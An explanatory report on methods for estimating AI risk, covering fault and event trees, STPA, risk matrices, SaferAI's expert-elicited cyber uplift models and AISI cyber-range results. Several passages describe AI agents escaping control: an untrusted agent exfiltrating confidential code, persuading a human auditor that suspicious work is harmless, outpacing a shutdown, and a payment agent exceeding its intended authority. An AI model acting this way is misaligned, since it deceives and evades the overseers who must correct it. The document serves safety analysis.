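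AI systems have several likely common causes of safeguard failure. If a company uses a second copy of a model to monitor the first, the two may share blind spots. Upgrading a model can also make every safeguard tuned to the old one outdated at once.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower process called correlated control drift. It models a typical AI company whose developers use an AI agent to write code. The same policies shape the developers' instructions, the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the monitoring. Over months, staff grant exceptions, drop alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, and they all weaken the controls. Carlucci and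 colleagues worked from public documents and haven't confirmed that this drift happens in practice.

The simplest way to handle dependence is to estimate conditional probabilities, such as how often the second filter fails when the first has failed, as in the calculation above. When analysts know the common cause, they can add it to a Bayesian network with arrows to everything it affects. If they don't know the cause, they can use a copula, a mathematical function that links several variables while leaving the probability distribution of each one unchanged. Touzet and colleagues also suggest Markov chains for processes in which each step depends on the outcome of the previous one.

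All these tools need an estimate of how strong the dependence is, which is hard to get because joint failures are rare. At a rate of one in 1,000, testers would need 1,000 harmful attempts to expect one joint failure.

In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues rely on conditional estimates and shared causes, and leave out copulas for simplicity. They admit to one gap that affects the total. More criminals will probably attempt an attack as it becomes likelier to succeed, but the models don't measure this link. If N is the number of attempts and P the chance that each succeeds, the expected number of successes is:

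E(N × P) = E(N) × E(P) + Cov(N, P)

E is the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when N and P tend to rise together. Leaving out a positive covariance makes the estimate too low.

### Why SaferAI modelled broad tactics

Security specialists have their own version of the fault tree, called an attack tree, which sets out the ways an attacker could reach a goal in a particular system. Murray and colleagues decided against using an attack tree of one typical small firm's network to represent all small firms, for three reasons. AI may help an attacker in one network and hardly at all in another, so no single network is typical. There is little data on specific set-ups. And a detailed tree has so many branches that experts might never finish estimating them, let alone the dependencies between them.

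Instead, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. It groups attacks under 14 broad tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. For each scenario, they kept the tactics whose failure would clearly ruin the attack. They divided a tactic into narrower techniques only when this seemed useful, for example because AI helps much more with one technique than another.

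The researchers then assumed that every tactic they kept is necessary and either succeeds or fails. The first assumption leaves out anything that improves the attacker's chances without being essential. It also makes the result too low if attackers can skip a step that was treated as necessary, because the model still multiplies by that step's probability of success.

The assumption of simple success or failure leaves out partial success. If the ransomware group locks half of a firm's files, the firm may still lose a week's trade, but the locking can only be a success or a failure in the model. Counting it as a failure sets the harm to zero, and counting it as a success may overstate the harm.

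Attackers may also use a tactic several times in one attack. Murray and colleagues ask for a single probability covering all the uses, although the second use is often easier because the attacker can repeat what worked. They accept these losses of detail because a simpler model needs fewer estimates, costs less, and is less likely to fit a few cases too closely.

### Looking for unsafe control with STPA

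So far, every technique has needed something to go wrong at a particular step. Some accidents happen although each part does what its designers intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures to control a system adequately. The analyst works through four stages:

1. State the losses to prevent and the conditions of the system that could lead to them. STPA calls these conditions hazards, a narrower meaning than "source of danger".
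2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why those circumstances might arise.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that prepares payments, which an employee then checks and sends. The loss to prevent is money going to the wrong place. In the third stage, the analyst considers four ways any command can be unsafe.

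| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent starts sending payments itself, and nobody stops it |
| Someone gives it and it causes danger | A manager lets the agent use every company account when it needs only one |
| It comes at the wrong time | The employee stops the agent after the money has gone |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Permission meant for one afternoon stays in force for a month |

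In the last row, the manager lets the agent send payments on a busy day and forgets to withdraw the permission. The employee assumes the permission has lapsed and stops checking. Weeks later, someone asks the agent to clear the unpaid bills, and it pays one that the company is disputing. The agent has gone beyond what the company meant to authorise, even though it followed its instructions and the permission software applied its settings correctly. The process lacked any message to tell the employee that the permission still applied.

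*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also makes the general point that a loss can follow even when every component in a control loop operates properly. An analyst could add "permission left in force" to a fault tree but would have to think of it first, whereas STPA provides a procedure for finding it.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a scenario from a safety case sketch published by Korbak and colleagues. In the scenario, an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for research on the company's confidential code, and the danger is that the agent sends the code outside the company. Other AI models monitor the agent, a human auditor inspects suspicious work, and a security team can shut everything down. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then followed one hazard through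 the remaining stages and examined four unsafe commands in detail.

In one of them, the shutdown comes late. The security team notices an attempt to send out code but hesitates because an important project is nearly finished, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. In another, the agent persuades the human auditor that suspicious work is harmless. This requires an auditor who can be persuaded and a channel through which the agent can communicate with them. In a third, a software fault stops the command to clear the agent's memory from working, and nobody has arranged to check that the memory was cleared.

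Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that an unstructured search may miss. The evidence for this is limited, because Korbak and colleagues didn't mean their sketch to be exhaustive and a more detailed analysis was likely to add to it. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. In response to the complaint that STPA takes too much work, he cites a trial at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. According to Google's published account, the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the company had done it earlier.

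When Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their company with the coding agent, they also found a stop command that comes too late. In their version, this can happen without anyone hesitating for commercial reasons, because the warning may wait in a queue, or the company's procedure for approving a shutdown may take longer than the agent needs to do the damage. An event tree with the question "Does the company stop the agent?" could record this late stop as a yes.

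STPA produces a set of safety requirements, such as a maximum time between a warning and a shutdown, rather than a probability. *RL-STPA* (2026), a paper that adapts STPA to AI systems trained by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case method, in which the analyst establishes that a command could lead to a loss under bad conditions but not how often those conditions occur.

### Where chains of steps break down

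A simple chain works best when its probabilities stay the same from one attempt to the next, but attackers learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who fails 100 times and uses what they learned to design the next attempt. They warn that an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the risk of eventual success.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the attacker learns enough from the first 50 attempts to double the chance of success on each of the remaining 50, that probability rises to about 78%.

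But assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose half of all firms are impossible to break into and the other half give the attacker a 2% chance per attempt. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a single firm succeed with a probability of only about 43%, because repeated attempts don't help against the first half. An analyst needs to know whether the attacker mainly learns from failures or whether failures are mainly a sign that the target is strong.

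Attackers may also switch methods when one stops working. If false messages are the only attack method in the causal model, the analyst will count every attack that better staff training blocks as prevented, even when the ransomware group then carries it out with stolen passwords.

The AI system itself may adapt. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling a modern AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way they divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. An AI system may also fail in a way that the analyst never put on the diagram. Analysts can still diagram the tools, permissions and people around the model, which is one reason to apply STPA to the whole system.

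Defenders also respond to attacks. After a wave of ransomware, firms buy better backups and fewer pay the ransom, so the probability of payment may be much lower at the end of the year than at the start. The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so this year's harm can't change this year's defences. Analysts can get around this by making a copy of the network for each month and letting the harm in one month affect the defences in the next, but this requires many more estimates.

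Markov models represent changes over time directly, but their size soon becomes a problem because ten true-or-false conditions already give 1,024 possible states. Murray and colleagues chose a single network that doesn't change over time because their forecasts cover only one year and data is scarce.

Slow social harm may have no initiating event. If people gradually stop checking what AI systems tell them, the scenario doesn't begin on any particular day, and each effect can strengthen its own cause. Koessler and Schuett think fault and event trees are too simple for this kind of problem because they reduce it to a single sequence of yes-or-no events. They recommend causal mapping, in which people with different knowledge work together to draw the causes and consequences of an issue and how these affect one another.

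Carlucci and colleagues found a loop of this kind inside their AI company. The agent writes code and tests, which the developers add to the company's collection. The agent reads that collection before its next task, and reviewers use it to judge what normal code looks like. If the agent has a consistent bias, the bias gradually enters the tests meant to catch it.

They found this loop using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts map everyday activities and consider how ordinary variations in one affect the others. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't suit an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

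### Choosing a technique

The choice depends mainly on how the harm comes about and on whether someone needs a number at the end.

| Kind of scenario | Suitable technique | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| A known starting event, followed by steps in a clear order | Event tree | A probability for each outcome, including partial harm |
| One specific harm with several possible causes | Fault tree | The combinations of causes that are enough to produce it |
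| Several paths with safeguards on both sides of a critical event | Bow-tie | A picture of which paths lack protection |
| Steps that share causes, with new evidence arriving over time | Bayesian network | Probabilities that take the shared causes into account |
| An AI agent working under the control of people and software | STPA | Unsafe commands, their causes and requirements to prevent them |
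| Gradual change with no clear beginning | Causal mapping or FRAM | A map of influences, usually without probabilities |

An event tree is a sensible start for the ransomware group, and a Bayesian network becomes worthwhile once the analyst wants to include differences between firms. The analyst might use STPA to find the payment agent's forgotten permission, then add it to an event tree to estimate how often it leads to a loss.

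It is less clear whether quantification works for a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that quantification currently fails at every stage, because there is no established list of steps, no past catastrophe to learn from and no mature test of how AI models tend to behave. They declined even to rank the dangers they found, because figures based only on public information would seem more reliable than they are. One of them, Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, is also an author of the cyber report. The two positions are compatible for now, because SaferAI has tested its method in depth only on cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard catalogue of tactics and years of incident data.

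## How likelihood and severity are scored

After breaking a scenario into steps, analysts judge how likely it is and how much harm it would do. They can choose from a fixed set of ranges, such as "between 1% and 10% a year", or estimate a number for each part of the scenario and calculate the total. Choosing a range is quick, so analysts can get through many scenarios. Estimating numbers can take months of expert work, but analysts can then find that an AI system triples the harm from an attack, or that a safeguard halves it, even when both the old and new figures fall in the same range.

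### Bands and risk matrices

Wisakanto and colleagues use ranges, which they call bands. The assessor fixes a period, such as one or five years, and gives each scenario a likelihood level and a severity level. Most of the nine likelihood levels span a factor of ten. The six severity levels describe unemployment, environmental damage and social unrest as well as deaths and financial losses.

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Example |
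|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | A third world war |

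The severity bands widen as the harm grows. The deadliest event in level 2 kills about 35 times as many people as the least deadly, and in level 5 the ratio is more than 140. Wisakanto and colleagues made the higher bands wider because harm from AI could spread from a local incident to a whole civilisation.

Scoring deaths and financial damage on one scale requires an exchange rate between them. Four of the six levels equate one death with $10 million in damage, but level 4 equates it with $1 million. So a scenario that causes $100 billion in damage reaches level 4, while one that kills 10,000 people reaches only level 3, even though the two are equal at $10 million a death.

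To find the likelihood level, assessors estimate the steps of a scenario and combine them. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified version:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a chat model can write messages that deceive employees. If it can, the assessor estimates a 50% chance that criminals will use it for extortion within a year and, if they do, a 10% chance that the extortion will cause at least $10 million in damage. Multiplying these invented figures gives 4.5%, which falls in the 1% to 10% band.

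Multiplying the probabilities only works if the assessor can give fairly exact figures. If they know only that each of the three probabilities lies between 10% and 100%, the product could be anything from 0.1% to 100%, which covers three bands. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest narrowing the range with explicit arguments, for example by citing evidence that the system lacks an ability the attack requires.

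A risk matrix then turns each pair of levels into a single risk level from 0 to 9. These are the rows for the five most likely bands:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% to 10% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
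| 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Risks of very different sizes can fall in the same cell. A 1.1% chance of 2 deaths and a 9.9% chance of 18 deaths both belong in the second row under severity 1. The expected number of deaths is 0.022 in the first case and 1.78 in the second, which is 81 times as many.

The scoring can also rank scenarios in the wrong order. A 1-in-11,000 chance of 3 million deaths (about 273 expected deaths) gets risk level 4, while a 1.1% chance of 20 deaths (0.22 expected deaths) gets level 5. Few governments would worry more about the second scenario than the first, though a government might have reasons to rank risks by something other than expected deaths.

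Analysts can't add risk levels together, because two scenarios at level 4 don't make a level 8. Wisakanto and colleagues instead report the highest level that any scenario reaches, so that many low scores can't hide a high one. A system with fifty scenarios at level 5 therefore gets the same top score as a system with only one. Readers have to check a separate table, which counts the scenarios in each cell, to see the difference.

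Wisakanto and colleagues accept this loss of detail because nobody has failure statistics for events that have never happened, and giving an exact probability would overstate what assessors know. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a good argument for using bands to sort a long list of scenarios and find those that need more work, but a weaker one for using them to decide how much harm a particular release would add.

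### SaferAI's six steps

At SaferAI, Murray and colleagues estimate quantities instead. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate these quantities for a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as scores on standard tests, that show how capable an AI system is.
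5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a probability distribution for the total harm.

The first two steps produce the scenario and its causal model. For a deliberate attack, the model has four main quantities:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

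Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts separately because AI can affect them in different ways. It may draw in people who couldn't have carried out the attack before, and may let experienced criminals work faster. They calculate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

#### The baseline

For their cyber report, Murray and colleagues took baseline figures from government agencies, police forces, security companies and the specialist press. These sources have large gaps because criminals don't publish their failed attacks and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Different sources also give very different values for the same statistic. One security expert reviewed each baseline model, and the researchers usually accepted the expert's corrections.

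Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three, which is reassuring, but this was only one reviewer. The cyber report still warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, and suggests that several experts could each build a baseline from scratch.

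The baseline may also include some AI-assisted crime. Much of the data covers roughly the two to three years before the study, and by May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the tasks in one of the two tests the researchers used. If criminals were getting useful help from such models, the baseline is too high, so the estimated uplift is too low.

#### The indicators

Nobody can observe how often a criminal group would succeed with an AI system that doesn't exist yet. The researchers therefore link each quantity to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers test AI models. They looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. They wanted one that AI models hadn't mastered, that other researchers trusted, and whose tasks resembled real attacks. They also wanted fixed scoring rules, because scores can change if another AI model does the marking. Finally, they needed to be able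 to rank the tasks by difficulty. Two benchmarks met most of these requirements:

- Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The researchers ranked them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.
- BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. An AI model must find, exploit or repair each flaw. Because the benchmark had no reliable measure of difficulty, the researchers had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked a security expert to check part of the result.

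The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They mostly used Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve breaking into working systems. Neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving employees, so for that step the experts had to extrapolate from an AI model's technical ability.

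#### The IDEA protocol

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting probability estimates from specialists. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, compare their reasons and then estimate again.

The questions are hypothetical. An expert might be asked to suppose that a certain coding task is the hardest one an AI model can solve, and then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the model would be to develop a particular kind of malware. The hardest task a model can solve is defined as one where the model succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and easier ones, but usually fails on harder ones. The researchers encourage experts to consider what else such a model could do, as well as the skill the task requires.

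For every question, the expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. For example, an expert might put a step's chance of success between 20% and 50%, with a best guess of 30%, and be 80% confident in the range. Letting experts set their own range and then state their confidence in it is meant to reduce overconfidence.

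The experts first make their estimates alone and write down their reasons. They then meet online to discuss the differences between their estimates. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, lead the discussion and question the experts' reasoning. Afterwards each expert makes a second set of estimates alone, and the researchers combine these without requiring the experts to agree.

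The model of ransomware against small firms has ten quantities, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so an expert must answer 50 questions in each round. To save time, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part.

The nine human experts estimated only the scenario in which ransomware is used against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used LLM estimators, which are large language models told to answer as security experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, took one set of estimates from each, and asked a human expert to check for implausible values. Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, and the human experts gave much larger increases in harm than the LLM estimators did.

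Linking the estimates to benchmarks makes the estimates reusable. When a company releases a new model, analysts can find its score and read off the matching estimates without consulting the experts again. They can also look at the estimates for scores that no model has reached yet.

#### From estimates to a total

An expert's best guess can differ from the average of the values they consider possible. Suppose an expert thinks there are probably 100 criminal groups, but that there could be as few as 60 or as many as 300. The average should be higher than 100, because the possible values extend much further above 100 than below it.

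SaferAI turns each expert's answers into a curve that shows how probable the different values are. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of groups it uses a related curve called PERT, whose mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here *m* is the best guess, and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values. The researchers choose *a* and *b* to fit the expert's stated range and confidence. If *a* is 60 and *b* is 300, the mean is (60 + 400 + 300) / 6, or about 127 groups.

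The researchers then use Monte Carlo sampling, which means calculating the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, they pick one expert at random, draw a value for every quantity from that expert's curves, and multiply the values to get the harm per year. The results show which amounts of yearly harm are likely given what the experts believe.

All the values in a round come from the same expert because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. Suppose one expert expects 50 groups with a 5% chance of success, and another expects 150 groups with a 15% chance. If each group makes one attempt, the first expert's figures give 2.5 successes and the second's give 22.5, for an average of 12.5. Averaging the inputs first would give 100 groups with a 10% chance, or only 10 successes.

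If 90% of the rounds give more than $1 billion, the experts' answers support 90% confidence that the *average* annual harm is above $1 billion. Losses in a particular year could still be much lower or higher because of luck, which the calculation leaves out.

Rare disasters also make average losses hard to estimate. Suppose 999 ransomware attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $100 million. The average is about $200,000, and half of it comes from a single attack. An expert who thinks mainly about typical attacks will give a figure close to $100,000. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk in such cases, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

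### The ransomware example in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 groups like the one in the running example each try to extort 10 small firms a year. An attempt succeeds if the group deceives an employee, gets into the network and locks the files. The damage is the average loss to the firm, whether or not it pays. Without AI, the three steps have success rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, so an attempt succeeds 6% of the time:

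100 × 10 × 0.06 × $200,000 = $12 million a year

With AI, there are 130 groups and each makes 12 attempts. The three success rates rise to 42%, 50% and 60%. None of these is a dramatic change, but together they more than double the overall chance of success, to 12.6%. The average damage also rises slightly:

130 × 12 × 0.126 × $220,000 = about $43 million a year

The marginal risk is the difference, about $31 million a year. Total harm is 3.6 times as high as in the baseline.

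An analyst could add the changes one at a time to see which contributed most, but the answer would depend on the order. The higher success rate adds $13.2 million if it comes first and $22.7 million if it comes last, after the other changes have already made the total larger.

Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The analyst takes the logarithm of each quantity's ratio and divides it by the logarithm of the total ratio. For the success rate, this is log 2.1 / log 3.6, or about 58%.

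| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 20% |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Probability of success | 0.06 | 0.126 | 2.1 | 58% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 7% |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. SaferAI uses the same calculation. It is a form of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that produced it.

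To estimate what a safeguard would achieve, an analyst should change the quantity it affects and recalculate the total, because the shares in the table aren't shares of the money. If a safeguard returned the success rate to 6% and left everything else unchanged, the total would fall from about $43 million to $20.6 million. This would remove about 72% of the added harm, although the success rate's share in the table is 58%.

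Like SaferAI's cyber models, the calculation assumes that every group can use the AI system freely. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could include the probability that attackers get past a company's safeguards. If only half the groups get useful help and the rest stay at the baseline, the added harm falls by half and the total is about $28 million.

The risk matrix would give the example risk level 4 both with and without AI, so it would not show the 3.6-fold rise. In either case, at least $10 million in damage is likely, and the total is far below the $200 million needed for severity level 2.

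### What the cyber study found

Murray and colleagues scored each of their nine scenarios three times. The first score was the baseline. The second was for the best AI available in October 2025, which they represented with Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent's 12.5% on BountyBench. The third was for a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. AI systems have improved since October 2025, so the second score no longer reflects the best AI available.

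With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The biggest relative increase was for amateurs using phishing and email fraud. The LLM estimators' rationale was that AI could already write personalised emails and research their recipients. Estimated harm was much higher still with the hypothetical system. For sabotage of large infrastructure, for example, the rationale was that the AI of 2025 couldn't yet help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a system able to solve all the tasks probably could.

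None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the LLM-generated estimates accounted for limits on attackers such as a lack of infrastructure and the risk of getting caught. The results did not consistently show that AI helps beginners more than skilled attackers, or the reverse.

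The paired scenarios for small and large firms gave no clear evidence of target uplift, which is when ransomware groups move to better-defended victims. The estimated number of groups attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. Results for infrastructure were mixed, as more attackers targeted large facilities but successful attacks increased more against small ones.

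The method works poorly for target uplift when nobody has tried an attack before. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any ratio still gives zero. An expert would have to choose an absolute number with no past figure as a guide.

#### Why two estimates fell

In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large firms, estimated harm was lower with the AI of late 2025 than without any AI. This difference may be real because, according to the LLM estimators, AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. However, the estimators also predicted that a top state's hackers would keep such problems small.

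Murray and colleagues also blame how the LLM estimators handled uncertainty. The estimators often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more even ones, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. In the earlier example, a best guess of 100 groups with limits of 60 and 300 gave a mean of about 127. If an LLM estimator predicts that AI will raise the number to 105, with limits of 90 and 120, the mean becomes 105. The model then shows a 17% fall, although the estimator predicted a rise.

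The same effect lowered individual quantities in scenarios where the total rose. In those scenarios, the total uplift may be too small, and the shares assigned to each quantity may be wrong.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They describe the results as illustrative and think the figures are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which kind of attack needs attention first. An error that affects every scenario equally cancels out in a comparison. But the error from narrow ranges was larger where the baseline was more lopsided, so the order of the scenarios needs checking too.

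### Asking for the total instead

This procedure assumes that experts answer small questions better than large ones. An analyst could instead describe an AI system to the experts in detail and ask how much damage it will cause in a year.

Murray and colleagues find that narrow questions show which step contributes most to the risk and where more research would help, but they stop splitting a step when a further split would leave out some of the attacker's methods. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

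A more serious worry is that the model may leave out something large enough to change the whole result. If ransomware becomes much more profitable, far more criminals may take it up. In the invented example, having 300 groups instead of 130 would raise the annual harm to about $100 million. But firms that are losing money to ransomware will improve their defences. If this reduced the success rate to 5%, with 130 groups, the annual harm would be about $17 million. Defenders could also use the same AI system to find and fix their own flaws, the easiest victims might run out, or a government might step in once the losses became obvious. These possibilities matter much more than whether one step succeeds 42% or 45% of the time.

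An expert who estimates the total can in principle take all of this into account. SaferAI's models capture only part of it, through the experts' estimates of the number of attackers, and don't cover in detail how defenders would respond.

Supporters of splitting reply that a single question about total damage hides the expert's reasoning and, like a vague scenario, lets experts answer different questions without noticing. Estimating the links between quantities would help with feedback, but experts would have to supply those estimates too, and a bad one could make the result worse.

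However, experts can agree on narrow questions and still disagree about the total risk. Suppose two experts accept the same figures for attackers, attempts, success and damage, but one expects total harm of $10 million and the other $100 million. If they mean the same thing by total harm, at least one of them must reject the way the model combines the figures. If a report included only the four agreed inputs, readers wouldn't see this dispute, and the total would reflect the choices of the people who built the model.

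The simplest test would be to use both approaches. Experts could estimate the total before seeing the model's result, then explain any large gap between the two. The researchers could add any better defences that the experts were counting on but the model left out, and the experts could revise their totals if they had forgotten how many steps an attack needs. In SaferAI's cyber study, the experts estimated only the parts, so the study can't show which approach is more accurate.

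### What happened to the first reactor estimates

Supporters of numerical estimates often point to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). Before the study, American regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was extremely unlikely, which required probabilities.

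The study met with intense criticism, and in 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected part of its findings. But the study had also found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the spectacular failures that had worried regulators. In March 1979, such minor faults led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The study had identified an important source of danger, even though experts had good reason to distrust its numbers.

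Because the assumptions were written down, critics could challenge a particular data source or calculation, and later engineers could improve it. Probabilistic analysis later became central to nuclear regulation. SaferAI hopes the same will happen with AI, and publishes its estimates partly to invite criticism of this kind.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited. Nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves, and they knew from the reactor's design how one failure would lead to another. In the cyber models, AI's effect on each step is a matter of judgement, and so is much of the structure that connects the steps.

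To improve their models, analysts also need to check predictions against events. Murray and colleagues propose comparing their results with yearly figures for real losses, as long as the methods for collecting those figures stay the same. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the figures show no change, analysts should review both the estimates and the choice of variables. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime would be much harder to prove wrong.

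## What tests, trials and incidents say about likelihood

Most of the numbers in a causal model start as judgements, which analysts correct using tests, trials and incidents. Each kind of evidence bears on only some of the numbers. In the ransomware scenario, an analyst needs to know the number of groups, how often each one attempts an attack, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage to a firm. Testing an AI model can help the analyst estimate the chance of success at some steps, but not the number of groups.

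### Benchmarks and simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models' cyber skills in two ways. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", which tests one skill at a time. In a cyber range, it has to carry an attack through a whole simulated network. The 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues built into their estimate of cybercrime comes from a range called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours.

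Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish that range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, April 2026). A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10, and AISI later gave 3 of 10. With the later count, the gap between the two models that Anterola and colleagues used is twofold, not threefold.

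AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The run counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If the runs were independent, the counts are compatible with a wide range of true success rates:

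| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Ten runs are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better at this range than the earlier one. An analyst who enters "60%" into a causal model should also enter its uncertainty interval.

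Cyber range results are mainly evidence about the steps after criminals get inside a network. The Last Ones starts at that point, so it provides no evidence about the chance of deceiving an employee, the chance that the firm pays, or the size of the loss. It also tests the model on a network that nobody is defending, with no penalty for setting off alerts.

Zero Energy is somewhat more realistic. Its computers had automated protection, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what it lacked, including security staff, any response to the intrusion, cloud identity services and real users. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security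 Centre (NCSC) said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Few dental practices have a security team, so the lack of security staff in the test matters less for the ransomware scenario than it would for an attack on a bank.

Where defenders matter, the analyst needs a separate estimate of the chance that they miss the attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measured something close to this in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85%. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack needs all three skills and that each score is the probability that one step succeeds. The chance of success then rises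 from 41% to 52%, and only better evasion can raise it further.

The ranges also provide some evidence about the number of attempts. The median successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, computing costs would hardly limit a criminal group's attempts. Fear of arrest might limit them, but the ranges don't measure it.

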